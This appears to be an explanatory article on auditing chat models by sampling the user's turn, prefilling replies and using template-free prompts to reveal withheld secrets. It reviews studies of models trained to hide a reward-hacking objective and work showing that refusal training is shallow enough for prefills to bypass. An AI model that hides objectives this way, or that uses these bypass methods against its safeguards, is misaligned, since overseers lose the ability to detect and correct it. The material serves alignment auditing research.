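# Sampling a chat model's user turn to surface what its assistant turn withholds

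## How one model can write both sides of a conversation

User-turn sampling is a method for examining chat models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The examiner has the model write the user's next message instead of its own next reply. This works because a chat model is a text predictor and can continue any part of a dialogue, including the human's. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests and keep certain things confidential, but they apply most of that training to the replies. Auditors, the people or other models trying to find out what a model conceals, therefore look for the withheld material in the user's messages, in replies whose opening words they have supplied, or in plain text with no chat format.

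### A chat is one sequence of tokens

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software samples one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. During pretraining, a developer feeds the model a vast body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues documents of any kind. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, largely using documents in the form of conversations.

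Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and much of the software for running them, describes a conversation in *Chat templates* as "still just a sequence of tokens". The chat template is the fixed layout that turns a list of messages into that sequence, with special tokens to mark who is speaking. For example, a typical template lays out a short exchange as one unbroken line: a marker that opens the user's turn, "What is the capital of France?", a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, "Paris", and another closing marker.

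The model runs the same computation at every position in that line. After "What is the capital of" it assigns some probability to "France", some to "Spain" and some to other continuations, just as it later assigns probabilities to possible answers. In ordinary use the software does not use the predictions inside the user's turn, because the person has already typed the words. It starts sampling only after it has appended the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. User-turn sampling deliberately produces this behavior, which a developer would ordinarily consider a bug.

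The markers that label each turn are conventions a model learns in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model but use different markers, and each does drastically worse with the other's. For the model, "the assistant" is therefore a learned association between certain tokens and a certain kind of text.

### What the training loss counts

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects example conversations and trains the model to predict them. Often the developer counts prediction errors only on the assistant's words. This is loss masking, and the formula is short:

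L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives it based on the tokens before it, and mₜ is the mask, which is 1 for tokens in assistant turns and 0 for all others. Training changes θ to make L smaller. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of one half, that token adds −log ½, about 0.69, to the loss. If it gave the user's word "capital" a probability of one in a thousand, that word would add 6.9 to an unmasked loss, ten times as much, and training would push the model hard towards writing such questions well. With the mask, the user's word adds nothing to the loss.

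*Pearl-Chat* (2026), a report on building a chat model for the Ugandan language Luganda, uses this formula divided by the number of counted tokens. The stated reason is that a small model should not use its capacity to predict what users type.

So masked training never directly teaches the model to write user text. It does teach the model to read user text, because the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁ that it uses to predict each assistant token include the user's words. To predict "Paris", the model uses internal states that it computed at the positions of the user's question, and training adjusts the weights that produced those states. The same weights generate the user's side when somebody samples it, so masked training can also change the user text that the model writes.

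There is some evidence that training a model on one side of a conversation affects how it writes the other. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, on conversations about mathematics. One variant computed the loss only on the assistant's turns, and another used reinforcement learning with rewards for the conversation. Neither had the model practise writing user turns, but the training still raised the share of its generated user turns that responded sensibly to the preceding answer. Training on user prompts can also improve a model's responses. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, fine-tuned 525 models with different combinations of weights, between 0 and 1, for prompt and response tokens. In many cases, training on the prompts alone made a base model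 better at following instructions.

Developers differ in whether they mask user text during training. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, states that its developers masked both the user's instructions and the control tokens. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used fine-tuning tool, the assistant-only setting is off by default. The tool then includes every token in the loss, the user's included, if the training data are lists of messages, but only the completion if they are pairs of prompt and completion. Two teams could therefore train on the same conversations with the same software and treat user text differently without deciding to. The makers of the leading hosted models often don't publish whether they mask user text, so claims about it are usually guesses.

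### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal training is post-training that teaches a model to decline particular requests. A developer collects such requests, pairs them with refusals, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Reinforcement learning commonly follows. The model writes several replies to a request, a person or another model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, an account of post-training, describes it as promoting knowledgeable and helpful responses from the Assistant character while suppressing ineffective or harmful ones. Both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning correct text in the assistant's turn.

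*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) provides a smaller example called Taboo, a model trained to keep one word secret. Taboo is a model organism, meaning a model deliberately given a known hidden trait so that researchers can score methods for finding it. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints about a word and the user guesses. In another 150 samples, the user demands the word outright and the assistant declines. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat to keep the result from being too artificial.

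The secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag", depending on the version) appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints. To check that it had, Cywiński and colleagues asked it to pick any word and give a hint to it, and another model judged whether the hint pointed to the secret word. The fine-tuned model scored about as well as a Gemma model without fine-tuning that had the secret word in its prompt.

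Since the word never appears in the training conversations, no user in them guesses it correctly. In one conversation, where the word is "gold", the user tries "diamond" and then "platinum". If the loss counted user tokens, it would reward the model for predicting wrong guesses. Masking user tokens out of the loss would avoid this, leaving a sampled user freer to say "gold".

### Four ways to sample the same model

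An auditor who wants the secret word can change the text that comes before the model starts writing. The table shows the layouts, with the special tokens described in words. The plain-text layout is an illustration, and the others follow examples from Cywiński and colleagues.

| Method | Text supplied, in order | What the model writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary question | Marker opening the user's turn; "What is your secret?"; closing marker; marker opening the assistant's turn | The assistant's whole reply |
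| Assistant prefill | The text of an ordinary question, followed by "My secret is:" inside the assistant's turn, with no closing marker | The rest of the assistant's sentence |
| User-turn sampling, no prefill | A complete question and a complete assistant refusal, each between its markers; marker opening a new user's turn | The user's whole next message |
| User-turn sampling, user prefill | A complete question, a refusal that invites a guess, and a new user's turn that begins "Yes, it's:" | The rest of the user's sentence |
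| Template-free completion | Plain text with no special tokens, such as "The secret word in the game was" | Whatever comes next in the document |

The baseline is an ordinary question, which the Taboo model was trained to handle. An assistant prefill keeps the model in the assistant role but supplies the start of its reply, which matters because a refusal normally shows in the first few words. Developers also use prefills for harmless purposes, such as making a model continue a half-written piece of structured data. Prefilling is more complicated with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Hugging Face notes that a prefill placed in the visible answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, while one placed in the reasoning leaves the block open.

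User-turn sampling without a prefill switches the model to the user role but gives it no opening words, and the output often doesn't read much like a user's message. Shekkizhar and colleagues had eleven open models answer standard test questions and then continue under the user's marker, and had another model judge whether each continuation was a real follow-up to the answer. Many of the turns repeated the original question or continued speaking as the assistant. On school mathematics problems, none of Qwen3.5-27B's turns were real follow-ups when the software always chose the most probable token, but 22% were when it drew tokens in proportion to their probabilities. An auditor using this method should expect to draw many samples and discard most of them.

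A user prefill reduces that waste by steering the user's message to the point where the secret would come. It also requires the auditor to make many choices. For the Taboo model, Cywiński and colleagues wrote ten assistant refusals and ten user openings, tried every pairing on separate validation prompts, and kept the best one. When such a sample reveals the secret word, the cause may be the change of speaker or the supplied opening, and distinguishing them requires a controlled comparison.

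Template-free completion drops the markers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), a study of models from Chinese developers, describes the best-documented layout. The text is written like a page from a report. It introduces an exchange between a person and a censored AI, gives the question and an evasive reply, adds a paragraph of analysis, and breaks off after the label "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue. It contains no special tokens, but it does have speaker labels in ordinary words, and one of them describes a character who answers frankly. Casademunt and colleagues credit part of the success to that character, so a layout like this tests more than the absence of the template.

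### What a model may be withholding

Researchers in this area group together three kinds of material, although their differences affect whether a sampled user would ever produce them.

Refusal training usually targets harmful instructions, which the model learned to write in pretraining, and refusals cover a wide range of topics. But in a conversation, users mostly ask for these instructions and assistants supply them. A generated user turn that asks a dangerous question therefore reveals none of the withheld instructions, though it may suggest how the model pictures its users.

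Researchers implant a secret, like the Taboo word, in one short fine-tuning run, and they know exactly what it is. The secret is often also something a user would naturally say. The clearest example is another model organism that Cywiński and colleagues built, which answers as if the user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. Real users know their own gender, so it isn't surprising when a sampled user turn states it.

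A model may also withhold censored facts, which were not planted for research, by making false statements or refusing to answer. Casademunt and colleagues assembled 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. Qwen3 models usually answer these questions falsely or evasively but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers took the true answers from a different model because the censored one was unreliable on these subjects.

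A user prefill can reveal one kind of withheld information and fail on another. With a user prefill, a small auditor model identified the hidden gender in more than 90% of trials. On the censored questions, user prefills made the two Qwen3 models *less* honest than asking them plainly. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words. The larger, Qwen3-32B, usually finished the user's sentence and went straight on to answer it, and the answer was nearly always still censored. Masking might partly explain why the larger model kept going, since a model that has not been trained to end a user's turn may not end it, but Casademunt and colleagues did not test this.

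### Sampling a user is not role-play

Many researchers need simulated users for other reasons, chiefly to test assistants in long conversations, and the most common way to get one is to instruct an assistant to play the user. In *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), the simulator receives a description of the person it is to play and a conversation history with the roles swapped, so that the real assistant's messages appear as user messages. The software records the simulator's reply in the public transcript as the user's next message, but the simulator wrote it in its own assistant turn, where all the refusal training applies.

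Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that assistant models imitate human users poorly because they are too orderly and cooperative, and that better assistants are worse at it. They instead trained separate models on the human side of about 344,000 real conversations. These models matched human users more closely when trained from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant, which hints that assistant training affects how a model writes as a user. However, a separately trained user model is of little use to an auditor because it is not the model under audit.

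Telling the assistant who it is talking to is also different from sampling the user's turn. An experimenter might state in the prompt that the user is a nurse and see whether the assistant becomes more forthcoming. The model still writes the assistant's turn, but with different information about the user. Some researchers call that information the "user persona", which is easily confused with "user persona sampling", the term Cywiński and colleagues use for having the model write the user's message.

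### Access

None of the four methods requires access to the model's internals. Cywiński and colleagues call a method black-box if it only feeds in tokens and samples the next ones. They include continuing a half-finished user turn, though they call it a non-standard affordance. An ordinary question needs only a chat window. An assistant prefill needs an interface that accepts the beginning of a reply. User-turn sampling requires control over where the template stops, and Shekkizhar and colleagues had to modify the templates of open models to do it. Template-free completion needs an interface that takes raw text. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can use all four methods, but a hosted service that assembles the token sequence itself can block everything except the ordinary question. White-box methods, which read or alter the model's internal activations, need the weights or a special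 arrangement with the developer.

### What the three views disagree about

Suppose the Taboo model declines when someone asks for the word but says "gold" when it finishes the user's sentence. There are at least three explanations, which differ on what a refusal attaches to when training teaches a model to refuse. First, the refusal may belong to the assistant as a character, or persona. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a different speaker need not share the Assistant's reluctance. Second, the refusal may depend on how a reply begins, in which case the supplied opening words led the model to say "gold" and would have done so in either role. Third, post-training may reshape the whole model, including the user's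 voice, so that a sampled user is partly the assistant under another label and will be candid only some of the time. These explanations predict different results when an auditor changes the speaker and the opening words separately, and they have different implications for what a developer should train next.

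## The view that refusal is tied to the assistant role

The view that refusal is tied to the assistant role starts from the fact that the same model generates every character's text in a transcript. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that the characters may therefore have access to the same knowledge without pursuing the same objectives. In the blog version, they describe the characters as all "running on the same brain". They had trained a model not to reveal a secret when writing as the assistant. The training did not cover what to do with the secret when writing as the user, so the model might reveal it in the user's turn.

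The argument assumes that the other characters can draw on what the assistant knows, and that they lack its reason for withholding it. Either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right. Most of the discussion concerns the second, but the first is less certain than it seems, because a good simulation of a person includes the person's ignorance. To write a convincing tourist who asks the way to the Louvre, for example, a model has to leave out directions it could easily have given.

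### Post-training as evidence about one character

The persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah gives this idea a general form. It treats the characters that a model learns in pretraining as a probability distribution over personas, and each post-training example as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. If h is a hypothesis about what the Assistant is like, and an example shows it answering x with y, the update resembles Bayes' rule:

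P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h)

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work in the Taboo model. The model starts with 90% on an Assistant who answers any question and 10% on one who can keep a secret. The frank Assistant would decline to name the word 5% of the time, and the discreet one 95% of the time. One training conversation in which the assistant declines raises the discreet hypothesis to 68%, and a second raises it to 98%. Real training adjusts weights by gradient descent, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah think the evidence is somewhat too weak to equate fine-tuning literally with this kind of updating. In the example, though, a conversation in which the assistant declines is strong evidence about the assistant and hardly any about the person who asked, so the update doesn't require the user to become discreet as well.

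Several findings fit this picture. Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. It had learned a fact about one character and applied it when playing that character. Outside the chat format, a model can also produce text that looks as if post-training had never happened. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats as bare text, it continued the line as part of a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem.

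*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu and colleagues, also provides evidence from model internals. It studies a direction in a model's activations that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. The paper concludes that post-training steers a model toward one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there.

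The theory also bears on how developers teach a model to withhold information, such as confidential instructions. If the assistant denies having any instructions in the training examples, the character most likely to say this is a liar, so the model may lie in other situations too. Marks, Lindsey and Olah therefore prefer examples in which the assistant openly declines to reveal them.

A model might also withhold information by switching to a character who lacks it, which makes auditing harder. For example, a model might be able to play both Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who feigns ignorance, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob isn't hiding anything, because he doesn't know what happened. If the model has learned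 to switch to Bob, an auditor who changes the speaker will learn about the Olympics only if the new speaker would know about them.

The formal statement by Marks, Lindsey and Olah does not claim that the Assistant accounts for everything a model does, or that a model always stays in character. They also report observations that fit a strict version of this view poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences affect even a coin flip that it writes in the human's turn. Post-trained models mostly reuse internal features from pretraining, but some of the few new features concern refusal. Refusal may therefore be partly new, and not just a trait of a character the model already had. It is unknown whether the new features extend the Assistant or belong to the model as a whole.

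### Building a model with something to hide

The founding experiment came a year before the theory was named. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, took Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial chat model, and gave it an objective, known to them, that it would conceal.

The objective concerned reward models, which are separate models that imitate human ratings and score an assistant's replies during reinforcement learning. The researchers invented an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 flaws in the industry's reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate in them, however inappropriate, and for answers that give the atomic number of any element they mention. Another Claude model wrote 522,670 documents set in a world where the study existed, including paper abstracts, company memos and webinar transcripts. The researchers then trained Haiku to predict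 these documents, much as in pretraining. After this training, Haiku gave the right answers to multiple-choice questions about the study an average probability of 90%, against 42% for ordinary Haiku, but its behavior had hardly changed.

Next they trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 flaws, using 74,177 example conversations and then reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that really had those flaws. They held back the other five, such as a supposed preference for compliments in Chinese-language replies. The model exploited these as well, in 45% of the cases where they applied, compared with 17% for ordinary Haiku. Compliments in Chinese and chocolate in omelettes have little in common except that reward models supposedly score both highly. The researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

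By default the model was fairly open about this, mentioning reward model biases in 23% of its replies when asked why it used an unidiomatic naming style in Python code. One of the invented flaws was already that reward models severely punish such admissions. The researchers then added reinforcement learning in which a quarter of the prompts were another model's attempts to extract the secret, and any reply that touched on it received a large penalty. On new extraction prompts, the share of revealing replies fell from 39% to 3%. They stopped after 100 training steps because longer training made the model's text increasingly incoherent, though they think a longer run might have made the model better at keeping the secret.

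The secrecy training applied only to the assistant's replies in chat format. The model is a good test of the persona view because the researchers knew exactly where they had trained it to withhold information.

### What each voice revealed

To sample the user's turns, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wrote nine conversation openings. In most, the user asked about the model's odd habits, such as its chocolate recipes, and in one the user asked for its hidden goal. The researchers drew 100 continuations of 500 tokens from each opening, in which the model wrote both the assistant's replies and the user's further messages. The user revealed information about the reward model biases in 11 of the 900 transcripts (1.2%), and the assistant did so in 2 (0.2%).

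Thirteen cases are few for a comparison. If they came from separate transcripts, and each was equally likely to come from either speaker, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real. However, the researchers report only totals, and one or two of the nine openings could have supplied most of the cases. The speaker is also less clear in about half of the transcripts, where the model left out the marker that should open the assistant's turn, probably because Haiku's original post-training had penalized writing it.

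In the transcript they reproduce, the assistant gives three evasive replies before the simulated user asks about "the Oxford study on AI biases", which the assistant then describes. The user confesses nothing, but it supplies a question that an auditor who had never heard of the study would not have known to ask. The secrecy training evidently did not block that question. When the researchers asked about the study by name, the model could list all 52 flaws.

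A control experiment shows that changing the speaker doesn't fully explain the disclosures. The researchers repeated the procedure with 30 ordinary chat queries in place of the pointed questions. Across 3,000 transcripts, the user revealed something in 3 and the assistant in 6. The user was no more forthcoming than the assistant in ordinary conversation, although nobody had trained the user to keep quiet. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model infers from a pointed opening that the user is an interrogator. This fits the worry about the tourist, since most users have never heard of reward models and a realistic simulation of one won't bring them up, while a simulated interrogator might.

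Dropping the chat format worked much better. The researchers wrote five plain-text passages, most of which describe an assistant with strange habits and break off just before giving the reason. Of 500 continuations, 57 (11.4%) attributed the behavior to reward model biases. One gave the secrecy rule itself as the root cause, saying that the reward model gives extremely negative scores to replies that acknowledge flaws in training.

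On the persona view, a narrator is an especially good character to sample because a narrator explaining an assistant's behavior, unlike a user, can be expected to know the explanation. But besides introducing an informed speaker, these prompts removed the role markers and ended on words such as "the reason for these behaviors is", after which an evasive continuation would be awkward. The 11.4% can't be credited to any one of these changes.

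### The price of one revealing sample

A rate of 1.2% may still be useful, since samples are cheap. If each sample reveals the secret with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n samples contain at least one revelation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The table applies the formula to the rates that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues measured.

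| What the model wrote | Revealing samples | Rate | Samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain-text narration about the assistant | 57 of 500 | 11.4% | 25 |
| Free text from an empty prompt | 12 of 500 | 2.4% | 124 |
| User's messages after a pointed opening | 11 of 900 | 1.2% | 244 |
| Assistant's replies in the same transcripts | 2 of 900 | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
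| User's messages after an ordinary query | 3 of 3,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The figure of 1,500 uses the rounded rate. The exact rate, two in 900, would give about 1,350, but with only two cases the difference hardly matters. The figure of 244 is also uncertain, because 11 cases in 900 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% to 2.2%, and so with roughly 140 to 490 samples.

At 500 tokens each, 244 transcripts come to about 122,000 tokens, the length of a novel, while twenty-five narrations are the length of a long magazine article. A model can write the transcripts for very little money, but a person or another model has to read them and recognize the one passage that matters.

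These estimates are optimistic for a real audit. The formula assumes that the auditor's openings work as well as the researchers' did, and the researchers knew the secret when they wrote them. Several of the openings mention the model's quirks, so an auditor would have to notice those first. The independence assumption also matters, because if one opening works and another never does, an auditor who picks the wrong one can draw thousands of samples without learning anything.

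### The leak from an empty prompt

The result from the empty prompt is the hardest to reconcile with the persona view, and Marks, Treutlein and colleagues raise it themselves. When they gave the model no text and let it write freely, it revealed the secret in 12 of 500 samples (2.4%), compared with 1.2% for the simulated user. The difference could be chance at these sample sizes, but an auditor would still have done at least as well without simulating a user.

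The likely cause is the way the researchers implanted the secret. After Haiku's pretraining and post-training were complete, they trained it on half a million documents that spelled out the secret. A model that writes freely tends to produce text like its recent training data. The researchers anticipated this and put a document tag in front of every synthetic document so that the model would learn to write such text only after the tag, but the secret still leaked.

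In a comment on the blog version, Samuel Marks called the rate from the empty prompt purely an artifact of the training, and expected that it would have been about zero if the documents had been mixed into pretraining. He thought the same artifact might be making the other personas more talkative. He also wrote that simulating the user was "only marginally effective", and that the narration worked much better but was harder to explain in a short post.

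The control with ordinary queries is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that any long transcript eventually drifts into the synthetic documents. If that were true, the user turn should also have leaked after ordinary queries, and it almost never did. The narration result is harder to interpret. Its rate is nearly five times that of the empty prompt, but the narration prompts describe an AI system with strange habits, which is also what the synthetic documents were about. They would therefore elicit those documents more readily than an empty prompt, regardless of who the narrator is supposed to be.

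The remaining effect is real but small. The other voices did not withhold the secret as fully as the assistant did, but in the one condition that changed only the speaker, the gap was about one percentage point. The result also depends on the model having been trained on text that states its secret explicitly. If an objective arose in reinforcement learning and no document described it, the model might have no ready-made sentence to repeat in any character's voice. This concern applies less to the Taboo model, whose secret word never appears in its training data, but Cywiński and colleagues sampled it with user prefills, which also don't isolate the effect of the speaker.

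### Training a second character to report on the first

If other characters have the knowledge but rarely mention it, one response is to train a character that will mention it, as Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) did in *Split Personality Training*. Dietz had been on the only team that failed to find the hidden objective in the earlier study's auditing game.

Their second character is stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on and off. The main model answers a request with the adapter off, so the second character cannot influence the answer. The software then replaces the marker that closes the assistant's turn with a new special marker and adds a short instruction to review the answer. With the adapter on, the model writes a review that ends with a verdict of pass or fail. The software deletes the review before the conversation continues, so the main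 model never receives it.

To train the adapter, Dietz and colleagues needed honest reviews of misbehavior that was not obvious from the answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 invent tasks, each with two sets of background instructions, one neutral and one that would tempt a model to misbehave. For example, the tempting version of an essay-marking task might tell the model not to upset the author. The model under study answered the tasks. Claude could see both versions and knew which answer came from which. It then wrote a first-person review as if it were the model that had given the answer. This produced 28,321 examples on 11 topics, from six models.

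The main test used an open copy of the reward-model experiment, based on Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic, which published the copy, had found that simple black-box methods failed to uncover its hidden objective. Half of the answers in the test exploited one of the fictional flaws, and the rest exploited none.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The secretive model, no adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
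| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Adapter trained on the secretive model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| As in the third row, but active only during the review | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| As in the fourth row, but active only during the review | 96.6% | 78.0% |

The 0% in the top row comes from a test of the review instructions without the adapter. One type of instruction has the model declare that its personality has changed and that it is now free of its training constraints. The secretive model wrote such declarations in its own turn and still admitted nothing, so announcing a new character in the assistant's turn was not enough to make the model adopt one.

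Dietz and colleagues overstate the improvement when they summarize their result as 96% accuracy against a baseline near 0%. A reviewer that passes every answer would get half of this test right, and ordinary Llama, which was not trained on the fictional flaws, gets 72% right. Any attentive reader could spot some of the flaws, such as chocolate in an omelette. Ordinary Llama also had no training as a reviewer. A fairer comparison would give it the same training and then have it judge the secretive model's answers, but the published baselines do not include that. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four instructions for each.

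The reviews' contents are better evidence than their verdicts. Many name the fictional Oxford study, or state that the model included a country's population because its reward model favors that. Dietz and colleagues also switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked about the model's behavior in other languages. The reply they print lists five habits, all on the original list of 52, including asking German speakers for tips and slipping color words into Spanish. This information could not have come from ordinary Llama or from the adapter's training examples, which contained none of the fictional flaws. The adapter trained on the secretive model's own answers was not even given examples about reward hacking in general. Still, the model had clearly been trained on text about the Oxford study, so the objection about spelled-out secrets applies here too.

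The bottom two rows of the table bear most directly on whether two characters can share one body of knowledge. In these versions, the adapter is off while the model reads the conversation and comes on only for the review. The second character therefore works from exactly the internal states that the first one produced, which is the closest anyone has come to two characters sharing one model's internal states. These versions work, with overall accuracies of 85% and 87%, but less well than those in which the adapter is also active while the model rereads the conversation. In the better versions, the second character forms its own reading of the answer instead of relying only on the first character's internal states.

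In a separate test on a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much a review depends on self-knowledge. When they swapped the background instructions so that these no longer matched the answers, the reviewer's accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. The same swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for a Gemma reviewer trained and tested on another model's answers, about which it can have no self-knowledge. The researchers attribute 4.5 points of the original drop to surface cues and the remaining 4.7 to the reviewer's knowledge of its own reasoning, and describe the split as approximate.

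None of this shows that a user character without special training would disclose what the assistant withholds. The second character is honest because Dietz and colleagues trained it on thousands of honest reviews, and an outside auditor without the weights can't install it. It also doesn't speak from the user's turn. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, describes the software as reopening the assistant's stream and continuing the review there. The same part of the template therefore produced denials with the adapter off and admissions with it on. This fits the persona view if "role" means a character with its own training, but counts against it if "role" means the label on the turn.

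The two characters also stayed fairly independent when attacked. In 30 attempts to manipulate only the main model into harmful output, the reviewer never approved the result, although attacks aimed at the reviewer often succeeded. The reviewer's clearest weakness was that it rarely caught invented statistics without specific training. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can make up a figure without representing it internally as false, which would leave the reviewer no hidden knowledge to report.

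## The view that refusal is decided in the first words of a reply

The narrations that exposed the hidden objective changed the speaker, but most of them also stopped just where an explanation was due. A rival to the persona view attributes the exposure to where they stopped. On this view, whether a model refuses is determined as its reply begins. After that, the model mostly continues in the direction the text is already going, and which character is speaking makes little difference.

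The arithmetic behind this is simple. If x is the question and w₁ to wₙ are the words of a reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) · P(w₂ | x, w₁) · … · P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose that before its secrecy training, the Taboo model started its answer with "My" half the time, and after "My" continued with "secret is gold" 80% of the time. Training could make this sentence rare by cutting only the probability of "My", to one in a thousand. Someone who asks an ordinary question would then get the sentence less than once in a thousand tries. But an auditor who starts the reply with "My secret is" would still get "gold" at least 80% of the time, because training didn't change the probabilities of the words after "My".

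### Comparing two models token by token

The idea that real refusal training works like this comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's tests on 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then gave such openings to base models, which have had no refusal training. The Llama base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully with no set opening, but only 2.1% to 16.4% when its reply had to start with a refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what was asked, and a base model has learned this pattern from ordinary text. So a developer could make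 a model look mostly safe by teaching it only the opening of a refusal.

To see whether developers had in effect done so, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model at every position in a harmful answer. They took the answers from another model and fed the same text to both. At position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

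D(k) = Σ_w p_chat(w | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) · log [ p_chat(w | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / p_base(w | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens w, and y₁ to yₖ₋₁ is the part of the answer that both models have been given. If the two models make the same prediction, D(k) is zero. In an invented example with only two possible continuations, the chat model starts a reply by giving a refusal 96% and an answer 4%, while the base model gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is then about 2.05. Twenty tokens later, the chat model is at 60% and 40%, the base model is at 50% and 50%, and the divergence is about 0.02.

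In both the Llama pair and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Post-training had changed how the models start a reply to a harmful request far more than how they continue one. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the refusals away, the predictions for the first few tokens again changed the most.

A prefill experiment partly fits this view. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to write something harmful in 42.1% of cases. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty, so most of the effect came from the first five. But with forty tokens, the judge, GPT-4, still found nothing harmful in 43% of the continuations, so even this model had some resistance left after a harmful opening.

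### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for each stage of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example replies, and they don't naturally write ones that begin to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a reply that starts badly, so it gets no penalty for how it would continue one.

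The mathematics of the training loss also helps explain why refusal is decided early. If a token has probability p, the loss pushes up its score inside the model with strength 1 − p. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of a refusal, the push is 0.98. If it already gives a later word 0.95, because refusals usually continue that way, the push is only 0.05. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that the updates at the start of training concentrate on the early tokens if a base model becomes nearly certain of the next word once a reply is under way.

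Their data don't fully support the assumption. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probability of the next word rose steeply after the first positions, but only to about 0.5. By the formula above, later words would still get about half of the largest possible push. That explains why training affects the opening more, but not why it would leave the rest nearly untouched.

Lyu and colleagues also report that harmful text later in a reply can redirect the model even after a long refusal. So the opening matters because the model continues from it, and any other text the model continues from can have the same influence.

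Safety training can also affect more than the first words of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer, and finds that a staged training schedule raised average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR²* (2026), which describes a safety method for reasoning models, reports that the trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reply. The first-words view is best read as describing how developers have usually trained models, so an auditor can't assume it holds for a model whose training is unknown.

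### Inside a model that has received a prefill

Qi and colleagues inferred all this from the models' output probabilities. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked inside the models to find where refusal fails. Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open chat model small enough to run on an ordinary processor. It refused all 100 harmful requests when asked plainly, but only 3 when Kwon started its reply with a few agreeable words.

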